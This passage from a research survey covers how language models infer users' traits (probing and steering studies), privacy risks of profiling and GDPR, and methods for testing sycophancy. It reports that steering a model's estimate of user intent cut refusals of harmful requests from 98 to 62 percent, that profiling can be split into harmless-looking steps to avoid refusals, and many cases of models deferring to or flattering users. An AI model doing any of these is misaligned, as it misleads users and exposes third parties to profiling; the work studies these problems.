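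The hardest test used real conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. The decoder matched their stated gender 61 percent of the time, versus 56 percent when Llama was asked directly. For studying a user model, agreement with Llama's revealed belief matters more than accuracy. The decoder matched that belief 73 percent of the time and predicted it better than a linear probe trained on the stated genders did.

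The 73 percent figure calls for some caution because it excludes conversations in which Llama was inconsistent about the user's gender, which are probably harder to predict. To obtain the revealed beliefs, Choi and colleagues had Llama write a mock Wikipedia summary and an obituary for the user, and kept only the conversations in which both implied the same gender. They found no requests that worked as well for other attributes or for the larger Llama model. For example, a request for a story about the user nearly always produced a female character.

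Choi and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a different answer, then put them back into the original model. The model's replies usually changed to match with a decoder that read all the layers, but changed much less with one that read only a middle layer, although the two decoders had been about equally accurate. In another test, the researchers increased the activity of a few neurons that a separate method had linked to France, India or South Korea. The decoder's answers changed roughly in step with the model's replies, even though it had not been trained on such interventions.

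### Compressing a belief into 128 numbers

Transluce researchers later built a reader that passes activations through a bottleneck before predicting the model's behaviour (*Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a bottleneck, and trains it both to read and to change a model's beliefs about the user.

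The researchers get the labels from the model itself. After a conversation, they ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, varying the wording and the order of the options, and average the model's probabilities. This gives a distribution b over the possible values of each attribute.

They then use two copies of the model, neither of which they retrain. The first reads the conversation, and the second sees only a question about the user. A matrix A compresses the first copy's activations h at the end of the conversation from 4,096 numbers to 128. A second matrix, B, converts those 128 numbers into a vector that the researchers add to the second copy's activations h′:

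v = Ah, h′ → h′ + Bv

Training adjusts only A and B, to minimise

Σ b(x) log( b(x) / b̂(x) )

Here x runs over the possible values, and b̂ is the distribution the second copy gives. The sum is zero when the two distributions match. The second copy never receives the conversation, so any information it has about this particular user has to come through the 128 numbers.

To change the model's inference about a user from male to female, the researchers take the average v for users the model classifies as female, subtract the average for those it classifies as male, and add the difference through B. They then count how often the model's answer changes to the target. The table compares this method with steering on the full activations and with adding a random vector.

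| Model | 128-number vector | Full activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The compression keeps almost all the information that a linear probe can read, so the main gain is in control. Using the same v with a random matrix instead of B worked less well for 85 of 86 pairs of values in Llama, so where the vector goes in the activations evidently matters.

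Control is far from precise, however. In Llama, interventions on one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37 percent of the time on average. Real correlations between attributes may justify some of these changes. But if a vector for "learns slowly" also changed the model's estimate of the user's income, a researcher could not attribute a change in the model's advice to learning speed alone.

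Four attributes had nearly the same direction in all three models, with an average cosine of 0.91: adversarial to benign intent, distrust to trust of AI, low to high tolerance of AI errors, and hostile to conversational style. This is closer to a single good–bad axis than to the separate axes for competence and warmth that Geng and colleagues found in Qwen. The training data may have contributed, because just over half of the texts were adversarial prompts.

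Changing Llama's estimate of the user from adversarial to benign lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 98 to 62 percent. Changing its estimate of the user's gender or adding random vectors lowered the rate only to 87 percent. The model's estimate of a user's intentions therefore affects its replies even when the request stays the same.

### Plain statements and real conversations

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on plain statements work in ordinary chats. They put sentences such as "I don't have much money" before everyday requests and trained probes to predict the stated attribute. On messages built the same way, the probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on a measure that gives every possible value equal weight. On real conversations they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, compared with about 0.34 for guessing. Probes trained on what the model inferred about users in real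 conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations.

The two tests differ in their labels as well as in the style of their messages. The first set of probes learned to detect what a sentence stated, while the labels for real conversations were the model's own answers about the user, which may be wrong. The training messages also followed one template and drew on only 100 requests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did transfer from plain statements to names and jobs, but their test messages were short and synthetic.

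The failure still matters for comparisons because a probe that works perfectly on sentences such as "I learn more slowly than Tom" may fail in a long chat where the user's difficulties emerge only gradually.

### Carried forward or looked up again

A model could also use either a stored score or look-up for beliefs about the user. It could infer something from the first message and carry it forward in the activations of later messages, or return to the first message whenever the information becomes relevant.

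*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) tests this with 121 factual claims, such as "the Great Wall of China is visible from space." In each conversation, the user hints that they believe the claim, doubt it or are unsure. After three to six turns on something else, the user asks a neutral question about the original topic. A probe applied to Qwen3-8B at the end of that question identified the user's belief 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for word features.

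The next test blocked the last token's attention, in every layer, to the part of the first message that revealed the belief. Even a newly trained probe was then right only 38 to 40 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three options. A probe for whether the statement was true was still right more than 80 percent of the time, so the block had not disrupted the model in general.

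This result favours look-up. Tokens in the intervening turns could still attend to the first message, and the last token could attend to those tokens. If they had carried the belief forward in a form that the last token normally uses, the probe should still have detected it. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* acknowledges that the result doesn't rule out a stored belief that a linear probe can't read.

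It may not apply to traits either. A user's belief about the Great Wall matters for only a few questions, while their learning speed could affect most of an assistant's explanations, so training might favour keeping an estimate of learning speed available. The directions for beliefs about different facts were also nearly unrelated, with cosines of 0.1 to 0.2, and steering with their average had no reliable effect. Attributes such as gender have more consistent directions.

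Stability over a conversation cannot settle the question. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's readings barely weakened over more than five turns, and Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes on Llama stayed above 90 percent accuracy for six rounds after a plain statement. In both cases, the original statement was still in the prompt, so the model could still use it.

Between conversations, an assistant can retain an inference only through saved notes or old messages that it includes in a later prompt.

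### Testing a score from self-comparisons

These studies mostly treat traits as categories. One of Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes comes closest to a scale of ability, classing the user's reasoning as simple, moderate or sophisticated. Intervening on this attribute changed the answer every time in Llama, but only 55 percent of the time in Qwen and 60 percent in OLMo. None of the experiments varied how far above or below other people the user was. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's messages contrasted the user with a neighbour, but only to train the probe to ignore the neighbour.

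Suppose instead that a user writes, "I am the slowest in my class." The reference score depends on the size of the class. We can calculate it by counting the statement as one loss to each classmate and applying the Bradley–Terry model with standard normal priors. Or we can treat the ranking as certain and calculate the average lowest score in a class of that size drawn at random from a standard normal distribution.

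| What the user reports | Bradley–Terry score | Average score if the ranking is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Slower of two | −0.34 | −0.56 |
| Slowest of five | −0.94 | −1.16 |
| Slowest of ten | −1.47 | −1.54 |
| Slowest of thirty | −2.35 | −2.04 |

Both methods suggest that being slowest in a large class is stronger evidence than being slowest in a small one, but they differ on how much stronger. If a language model's estimate is the same for five students as for thirty, it may be responding only to the word "slowest". The text should also describe the class, since a student's rank alone doesn't determine their absolute level.

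A probe for this score would face the same problem as Chen and colleagues' probes, because the words "slowest" and "fastest" reveal the answer. The comparison between Eve and Dan offers a solution. The user reports being quicker than Ana on one occasion and slower on another. In one version, Ana is ahead of Ben in three of four statements, and Ben is ahead of Chloe in three of four. The other version reverses all of these results. Without a prior, the user's score is 1.10 above Ben's in the first version and 1.10 below it in the second, although the user says the same thing about themselves in both. The researcher should rotate the names here too.

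To measure the revealed belief, the researcher can ask, "How many hours should I set aside to learn the new billing system?" The answer is a number, so it can reflect small differences in the estimated speed, and it should be higher in the second version. In a matching conversation, someone else reports the same results about a colleague and asks how many hours the colleague needs. If the number of hours depends less on Ana's record when the question is about the user, the model may be treating the user differently, for instance by being more polite.

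The steering tests described earlier also apply here, with estimated hours as the outcome. To test whether the model carries the score forward, the researcher can add several unrelated turns, then block attention from the final question to the original comparisons.

Later messages can also provide evidence about the user's ability. If someone who claims to be the slowest in the class then quickly fixes a difficult bug, a higher estimate is justified. If the model's estimate changes just as much when the user mentions a hobby, the change more likely comes from a stereotype.

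## Privacy and profiling: measuring what comparisons reveal about users and others

A model that adapts its replies to a user may infer things the user never meant to reveal. Anyone else who has the user's text can use a model to make the same inferences. How much this matters depends partly on how accurate the inferences are, and accuracy varies widely between attributes.

### Demographic attributes in ordinary text

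In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users, such as age and income, from their comments. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 85.5 percent right on its first guess and 95.2 percent within three guesses. It placed one writer in Melbourne because of a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", which drivers make there.

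The researchers produced the answer key by reading the comments and kept only the answers they were reasonably certain about, which left 1,066 of a possible 4,160. The 85.5 percent figure therefore applies only to the quarter of attributes that a careful human reader could infer.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) later automated the whole profiling process in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, using four agents to plan the search, collect posts, extract attributes and resolve contradictions. Profiling one Twitter user with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a person needed about an hour. The table compares these agents with a single prompt on invented comments, where the right answers are known, and includes Staab and colleagues' results on real comments.

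| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit comments | GPT-4, one prompt, invented comments | GPT-4 agents, invented comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 88.1% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 95.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
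| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 75.6% |

A profile can also help identify a person by name. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles and entered their attributes into LinkedIn's search filters, which left fewer than five candidates for each. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left a single candidate. The researchers had no independent record of the users' identities, so they could not confirm the match.

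Private chats are more relevant here than public posts. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users stated their demographics. Llama-3.3-70B then inferred country with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect. A conventional classifier scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model was much better at inferring country but barely better at inferring age.

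### Why temperament is harder to infer

Personality results are much weaker. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews in which 555 American adults described recent emotional and social experiences. The models estimated each person's answers to a ten-question personality test taken in the same session. The highest correlation between estimated and actual answers was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a model with that correlation would pick the lazier of two random people 59 percent of the time.

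The estimates hardly changed when the researchers ran one of the models again, so consistent scores can still be inaccurate. A chatbot that can ask its own questions estimates traits more accurately. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 for the five standard traits in guided conversations. By the same formula, a chatbot with those correlations would pick the right person 62 to 70 percent of the time.

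One reason for the difference is that a single clue, such as the hook turn, can settle a demographic question, while temperament is a tendency across many situations, and an interview covers only a few of them. The answer key for personality is also less reliable, because it comes from a short questionnaire that measures it with error. This error can't explain all of the weakness, though. Even if only 60 percent of the variation in questionnaire scores reflected real differences in personality, a model that inferred personality perfectly would still reach a correlation of 0.77 with those scores.

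The choice of test cases also matters. Staab and colleagues scored only attributes that a human could see in the text, while Zhu and colleagues scored every person on every trait. When Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, applied the same method to demographic attributes and personality traits, most of the gap disappeared. They trained simple classifiers on more than a million Reddit comments and compared their F1 scores with those from always guessing the most common answer. The classifiers scored 0.25 higher for gender, 0.24 higher for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 higher for four personality dimensions such as introversion. These figures are probably too high, because the paper reported only combinations of trait and community that had looked promising in a preliminary search.

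Comparative statements avoid much of this difficulty because the writer names the trait. If a colleague says that Marek learns software more slowly than Tom, nobody has to infer this from Marek's prose style. The statement leaves uncertain how slow he is and whether the colleague is right.

### Measuring exposure

A natural measure of exposure is how much a set of statements reduces uncertainty about a person's score. For two evenly matched people, the formula given earlier makes the standard error of the gap 2/√n after n independent statements. That is 2 after one statement, 1 after four, 0.5 after 16, and 0.25 after 64. After 16 statements, a 95 percent interval around a gap of zero runs from −0.98 to 0.98, so either person's chance of coming out ahead next time could be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. Lopsided pairs reveal less per statement. If one person wins nine times out of ten, reaching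 a standard error of 0.5 takes about 45 statements.

Learning that Marek is close to Tom reveals little about Marek until the reader knows more about Tom. Suppose everyone's score has a standard normal prior, and remarks compare Marek k times with each of m evenly matched colleagues. The standard deviation σ of his score then follows approximately from

1/σ² = 1 + mk/(4 + k)

Exposure in bits is log₂(1/σ), so one bit means that the remarks have halved the uncertainty.

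| Remarks about Marek | Standard deviation of his score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| One | 0.91 | 0.13 bits |
| 16, all comparing him with Tom | 0.75 | 0.42 bits |
| 16, each with a different colleague | 0.49 | 1.04 bits |
| 16, with colleagues whose scores the reader already knows | 0.45 | 1.16 bits |

Comparisons with Tom alone cannot bring the standard deviation below 0.71, however many there are. Comparisons with people across the team reveal far more, and even more when the reader already has a ranking of everyone else.

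A researcher can apply this to a language model by asking it to rate Marek from 1 to 9, recording the probability of each rating, then deleting one remark and asking again. The change in the spread of the ratings shows how much that remark exposed. The spread can also be narrow around a wrong rating, so the researcher should report accuracy separately.

Zaman and Garimella used a simpler measure, the smallest share of a chat history after which the model's guess is right and stays right. When the model guessed the gender of men, the median was 5 percent, the lowest value the test allowed. But a program that always answered "male" would also score 5 percent for every man. Their measure therefore mixes information from the history with the model's default guess, whereas the change in spread is measured from the model's estimate before it reads the remark.

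### Memory and pooled remarks

A single message rarely contains 16 comparisons, but months of saved chats easily could. But one user's remarks all reflect that user's opinion of Marek. Suppose each speaker misjudges him by a personal amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the reader already knows the colleagues' scores. After 16 remarks from one speaker, the standard error of the estimate of Marek's score is about 1.12, and more remarks from that speaker can't bring it below 1. With one remark from each of 16 speakers, it is about 0.56.

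Pooling can also connect people whom no single chat compares. One user may compare Marek with Tom, and another may compare Tom with the rest of the department. An employer that runs one assistant for all its staff and keeps their chats would have both comparisons.

The evidence is better on what assistants save about users themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to memory for 80 people. Only 4 percent followed an explicit request such as "remember", though the researchers searched for requests by keyword and would have missed some that users worded differently. About half of the entries contained psychological information, for example that a user feared failure when making career decisions.

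Dash and colleagues report that OpenAI's documentation allows ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, but not sensitive ones such as health. Yet 35 percent of the participants had health information in memory. Users can view and delete entries. The data predate January 2026, when OpenAI introduced a more advanced memory that summarises what it has saved, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026).

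Advertising gives companies a reason to use such information. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise advertisements. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and to let users turn personalisation off. A company can keep conversations private from advertisers and still use its own inferences to choose advertisements. Only the account holder can turn personalisation off, so Marek can't use the setting to control what his colleagues' chats reveal about him.

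### People who did not write the text

Marek may never learn that the conversation exists, so he can't correct the user's account or add, for example, that he was covering two jobs during the last software change.

Little research covers third parties, even for assistants that listen through a microphone, where bystanders are an obvious concern. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) found no earlier systematic test of bystander privacy in these systems. The accuracy figures above are all for people judged from their own words, so they do not measure how well models judge someone from a colleague's remarks.

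Information about third parties can also spread without an attacker. *InferPriv* (2026) considers an assistant that remembers private facts and answers routine messages for its user. If the recipient can work out something sensitive about the user from a reply, the paper counts that as a violation, whether the assistant stated it or only implied it. The same test could cover what a reply reveals about Marek. If the manager's assistant writes to a training company, "Please book Marek the longer course", it passes on a judgement of him without quoting anyone.

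The judgement may well be wrong. With standard normal priors and an honest speaker, one remark that Marek is slower than Tom leaves about a 27 percent chance that Marek is actually faster. If the assistant saves the remark as a fact, later conversations will not reflect that doubt, and Marek could lose an opportunity because of one bad afternoon.

Models also misjudge some groups more often than others. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the model took 165 of 360 women for men and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain. Its explanations treated technical skill as a sign of being male or Western, and current interests as a sign of youth. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of harm, because lower accuracy would protect the privacy of people who fit the model's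 assumptions at the expense of those who don't, who may receive treatment meant for someone else.

### Rewriting and other defences

The usual defence is to remove names, places and other identifying words. Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool from Microsoft, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 to 55 percent. The tool worked best where the writer had stated the attribute outright. Accuracy across five attributes fell from 85 to 44 percent on those cases, but only from 69 to 62 percent on the hardest cases.

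Removing names does little to hide comparisons. If a tool replaces Priya, Tom and Marek with Person 1, Person 2 and Person 3, the ranking stays the same, and anyone who knows the team may recognise Person 3 from a job title or a story. Fixed labels would also make it easy to pool remarks about the same person across conversations. Using new labels in every conversation would at least make that harder.

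People are not good at spotting the risk themselves. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts that each revealed one of eight attributes, and asked which attributes a model could infer. Participants identified the revealed attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random guessing. They did best on location and relationship status and worst on occupation. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

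The researchers then told participants which attribute each text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. A model could no longer infer the attribute from 28 percent of the rewrites. ChatGPT succeeded 50 percent of the time on the same task. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal information, succeeded 24 percent of the time when it replaced words with placeholders and 12 percent when it replaced them with vaguer words. Both Rescriber figures count only the texts where it found something to remove.

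| Strategy in participants' rewrites | Share that hid the attribute |
|---|---|
| Making the text ambiguous | 71% |
| Using more general terms | 67% |
| Leaving words out | 63% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 58% |
| Paraphrasing | 37% |

These rates come from 124 rewrites that the researchers chose so that about half were successful. They are useful for comparing strategies, but a typical user would succeed less often. The figure for ambiguity is based on only 14 rewrites. The low rate for paraphrasing is easier to trust, because most of the sampled rewrites used paraphrasing and the reason it fails is obvious. When one participant changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", the model still inferred that the writer was a taxi driver.

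Paraphrasing also fails to hide what a comparison reveals, because "Marek takes longer than Tom" gives the same ranking as "Tom is faster". The manager could instead ask, "In what order should I move a team to new software if some people learn faster than others?" This would get most of the same advice without describing anyone.

Users can also make traits harder to infer by including deliberate errors. If a user reverses a random quarter of the comparisons between evenly matched people, each statement carries only a quarter of the information, so reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 64 statements instead of 16. The drawback is that the assistant then plans the rollout using false information.

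Software could rewrite messages before they reach the assistant. Dash and colleagues trained open models to do this, and over 94 percent of the rewritten queries no longer linked the user to sensitive information, while keeping most of their meaning. The test used models that only roughly imitate ChatGPT's memory, so the real system might still save something from those queries.

Companies could also train their models to refuse to profile people. The models that Staab and colleagues tested in 2023 seldom refused, with rates from zero for Meta's models to 10.7 percent for Google's. Better training could raise those rates, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) is pessimistic about blocking such requests. Its method for identifying the owners of pseudonymous accounts combines summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks harmless by itself. Someone could similarly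 rank colleagues by asking for a summary of each person's work and then a sorted list.

### What European law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which is broader than many technical studies assume. Dash and colleagues had a language model apply this definition to ChatGPT's memory entries, and the model labeled 28 percent of them as personal data. But the true share is probably close to 100 percent, because ChatGPT stores each entry under someone's account, so even an entry such as "prefers short answers" relates to an identifiable person.

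Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example by predicting their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. An assistant that ranks colleagues by learning speed to plan a rollout fits that description well. Profiling can be lawful, but it needs a legal basis, and the people profiled have rights over their data.

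Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, laws that authorise such decisions, and explicit consent. The article does not cover a decision that a manager makes independently after reading the assistant's advice, but it may apply if the manager always follows that advice. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

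Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to sensitive data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials' declarations of interests to be published online. It held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and that this was enough for the stronger protection to apply. By that reasoning, "Marek has been slower than Tom since his treatment" reveals health data, though "Marek is slower than Tom" by itself probably does not.

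Zaman and Garimella, citing the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, argue that the GDPR offers almost no protection against inferred data. Given the ruling in C-184/20, that claim is too strong, at least for sensitive attributes. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a false inference about someone's religion can also break the rules. The claim is more convincing for ordinary traits such as learning speed, where people must rely on general rights that are hard to use.

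Marek's case shows why these rights are hard to use. Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires a company that obtains personal data from someone else to inform the person concerned, unless that would take disproportionate effort. Marek can also ask to see his data and have it corrected. To comply fully, the company would have to work out which of the many Mareks in its users' chats is him, and so build the kind of profile he may be worried about. Under Article 11, a company need not collect extra information just to identify someone for this purpose.

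The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities and private companies since February 2025. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time from their social behaviour or from known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the original data. A single request to plan a software rollout is far from meeting these conditions. An employer that scored Marek from months of pooled remarks and passed the score to a landlord would be much closer.

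### Is a score in the activations personal data?

The GDPR does not mention activations, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether they can be personal data. On one side, the definition of personal data covers information in any form. In the Nowak case of 2017, the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, so opinions and assessments count as well as facts. If a probe can read Marek's score from the activations at his name, and changing that score changes the advice about him, the activations contain an assessment that affects him. The law also covers using data, so it doesn't matter that the score may exist for only a few seconds.

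Activations are thousands of numbers that nobody reads, and they contain no recognisable score until a researcher trains a probe to find one. Even then, a successful probe does not prove that the model has assessed anyone. Whether data can identify someone depends on who holds the data. The EU Court of Justice held in EDPS v SRB (2025) that coded data need not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable way to identify the people behind them. A cloud company that runs the model without access to the chats could argue that this applies to it.

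The message about Marek is already personal data, so the company needs a legal basis to process it whether or not a score the model infers from it is personal data too. The score clearly counts once someone extracts it and saves it with his name. The hard case is a score that stays inside the model, where the best evidence would come from interventions.

A right to correct such a score would be hard to apply directly, because correcting the activations for one reply would not carry over to the next. A lasting correction would have to change the saved remark or add Marek's account next to it.

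## Sycophancy and unequal answers: testing whether inferred standing changes the reply

Suppose a student asks an assistant about a statistics problem, gives a wrong answer, and adds, "I know more about this than my professor." The assistant might accept the answer because the student seems expert. It might also flatter the student, for example by saying that the professor is out of date. A student who writes "everyone in my class is better at this than I am" might get a simpler or worse explanation.

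Undue deference and flattery are both forms of sycophancy, but they can occur separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model can repeat the error with or without telling the user "You are fantastic". *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) adds that a model can praise a user while disagreeing. Poorer answers need a separate test because they can occur without agreement or praise.

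### When adapting to the user is legitimate

What an expert believes is evidence, so a model should sometimes change its answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model's answer is right with probability p, and the user, who is right on such questions with probability r, independently prefers the other one. Then

odds that the model's answer is right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

If p is 0.9 and the user is right 70 percent of the time (r = 0.7), the user's disagreement lowers the chance that the model's answer is right from 90 to 79 percent. The model should keep its answer but express less confidence. If the user is right 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to 32 percent and the model should switch. Switching makes sense only when r is greater than p, and a boast about a professor may be weak evidence that r is high.

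In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that researchers should judge a model's change of answer by the evidence it had at the time. A model sometimes follows good evidence to a wrong answer, or reaches the right one by an unsupported guess.

Simplifying an explanation can also be helpful. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) notes that matching the depth of a reply to the user's stated expertise can be appropriate. The simpler reply should still be correct and include the options and warnings the user needs. The steered model that said there were no direct flights to Hawaii failed this condition. Praise is legitimate if the model would give it to a stranger's work of the same quality.

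### Testing deference

To test for deference, a researcher keeps the question, the correct answer and the user's suggestion fixed, and changes only the comparison. One version reads "I think the answer is B. I know more about this than my classmate", and the other reverses the comparison. A classmate is a fairer comparison than a professor because either student could plausibly know more. Most students know less than their professors, so saying so adds little information, while claiming to know more may sound like a boast. The researcher also includes the two controls described earlier, a version with no comparison and one with an irrelevant comparison such as "I'm taller than my classmate".

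The suggestions should include right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) first recorded each model's answer without a suggestion. They then measured how often a wrong suggestion replaced a right answer, and how often a right suggestion corrected a wrong one.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 200 questions, 100 correctly and 100 incorrectly. The user then suggests a wrong answer to each question the model got right and the right answer to each question it got wrong.

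| Version (invented numbers) | Wrong suggestions adopted | Right suggestions adopted | Agreement with the user | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User knows less than a classmate | 12 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 27% | 65% |
| No comparison | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 35% | 65% |
| User knows more than a classmate | 32 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 47% | 65% |

Agreement is 20 points higher when the user claims to know more, but accuracy stays the same. The claim makes the model more willing to accept any suggestion, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Accuracy is unchanged only because the user is right exactly half the time. If the user were usually wrong, the same deference would lower accuracy.

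Each question appears in every version, so the researcher should compare the answers question by question. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model adopts the wrong suggestion on 24 only when the user claims to know more, and on 4 only when the user claims to know less. The adoption rate is then 20 points higher when the user claims to know more, with a standard error of about 4.9 points and a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 30 points.

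### Whose expertise counts

Early research treated sycophancy as a response to the user's identity. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites tests in which some models matched the user's views, including political ones, more than 90 percent of the time. Those tests mostly concerned opinions, where a model can agree with the user without giving up a correct answer.

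Users' claims of expertise have had little effect on how models answer questions with right answers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7 percent of the time on average. Any one model's rate varied by at most 4.4 percentage points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced. Seo and colleagues tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions and found that accuracy differed by at most 2 points between users who called themselves experts and users who said they were not. Accuracy fell much more, by 29 points, to 28 percent, when a wrong answer was presented as shared, with "We think the answer is X".

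Other people's expertise has had a much larger effect. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small models on medical questions with a wrong hint attributed to someone at one of four stages of a medical career. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a first-year student's hint lowered accuracy only a little. The same hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy on those questions to 15 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 29 percent for Qwen3-8B and 34 percent for Gemma-2-9B. The prompts required a single letter with no reasoning, so these figures may overstate the effect in ordinary conversation.

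Seo and colleagues also found that attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than any claim about the user's own expertise did. A model might therefore respond more to "my professor, who knows more than I do, thinks it's B" than to "I know more than my professor, and I think it's B". *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) varies what it calls the user's perceived expertise by attributing a suggestion to an attending physician or a senior economist. This changes both whose opinion it is and how expert that person is, so a test of the user's standing should present the suggestion as the user's own.

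Newer models show the same preference for credible sources. Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet). When a user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source presented as more reliable. They also deferred about equally whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply, which suggests that they were not simply seeking approval. But in both cases the models were told that only factual correctness counted, which may have suppressed any attempt to please.

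### Flattery and rivals

To test for flattery, a researcher can give a model two job applications, describe one as the user's and the other as a rival's, and ask it to rate each. Swapping the owners without changing the text shows how much each application's rating rises when it is described as the user's. Repeating the test with no owners named shows whether the model raises the user's rating or lowers the rival's. The researcher should count praise of the user separately, since a model can open warmly and still rate the work fairly.

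None of the studies described here compared users with rivals in this way. The closest evidence comes from personal disputes, where a model is given one person's account. Klem and Peters used 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dispute came in two versions, one from the original poster's point of view and one from the other person's. They counted a model as sycophantic if it told both people that they were not at fault.

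Researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through their chat websites and through the programming interfaces for developers. DeepSeek cleared both people in 43 percent of disputes on its website and 82.3 percent through its programming interface. But the websites generally produced more social sycophancy overall, which includes excessive validation and softened criticism. Results from one route may therefore not hold for the other.

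Clearing both people does not always mean siding with whoever tells the story. A model that picked verdicts at random would clear both in 25 percent of disputes, but it would also blame both in 25 percent. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the net advantage of being the teller:

advantage = share of disputes where both are cleared − share where both are blamed

With invented figures of 40 and 10 percent, the advantage is 30 percentage points. If blaming the teller counts as a verdict for the opponent, a person is 30 points more likely to get a favourable verdict when they tell the story than when their opponent does. A lenient model that blames nobody would also score highly. To detect this, the researcher can tell the story in the third person and ask about each participant separately.

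The two versions of a dispute, one told by each person, should contain the same facts. In one of Klem and Peters's pairs, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother describes a "much-needed" night out with coworkers, which gives the model a reason to be more sympathetic to her apart from the fact that she is telling the story. Once the facts match, the researcher can add a comparison such as "I have more experience with this than she does" to each version and see whether the model favors the narrator more.

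*SyPS* (2026) found that cues in the user's tone, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation, affect sycophancy, so tests with one neutral prompt may underestimate it.

Flattery in disputes can also change what people are willing to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Compared with people who used a non-sycophantic model, those who used a sycophantic one rated their own behaviour an average of 1.04 points more right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower.

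### Context and memory

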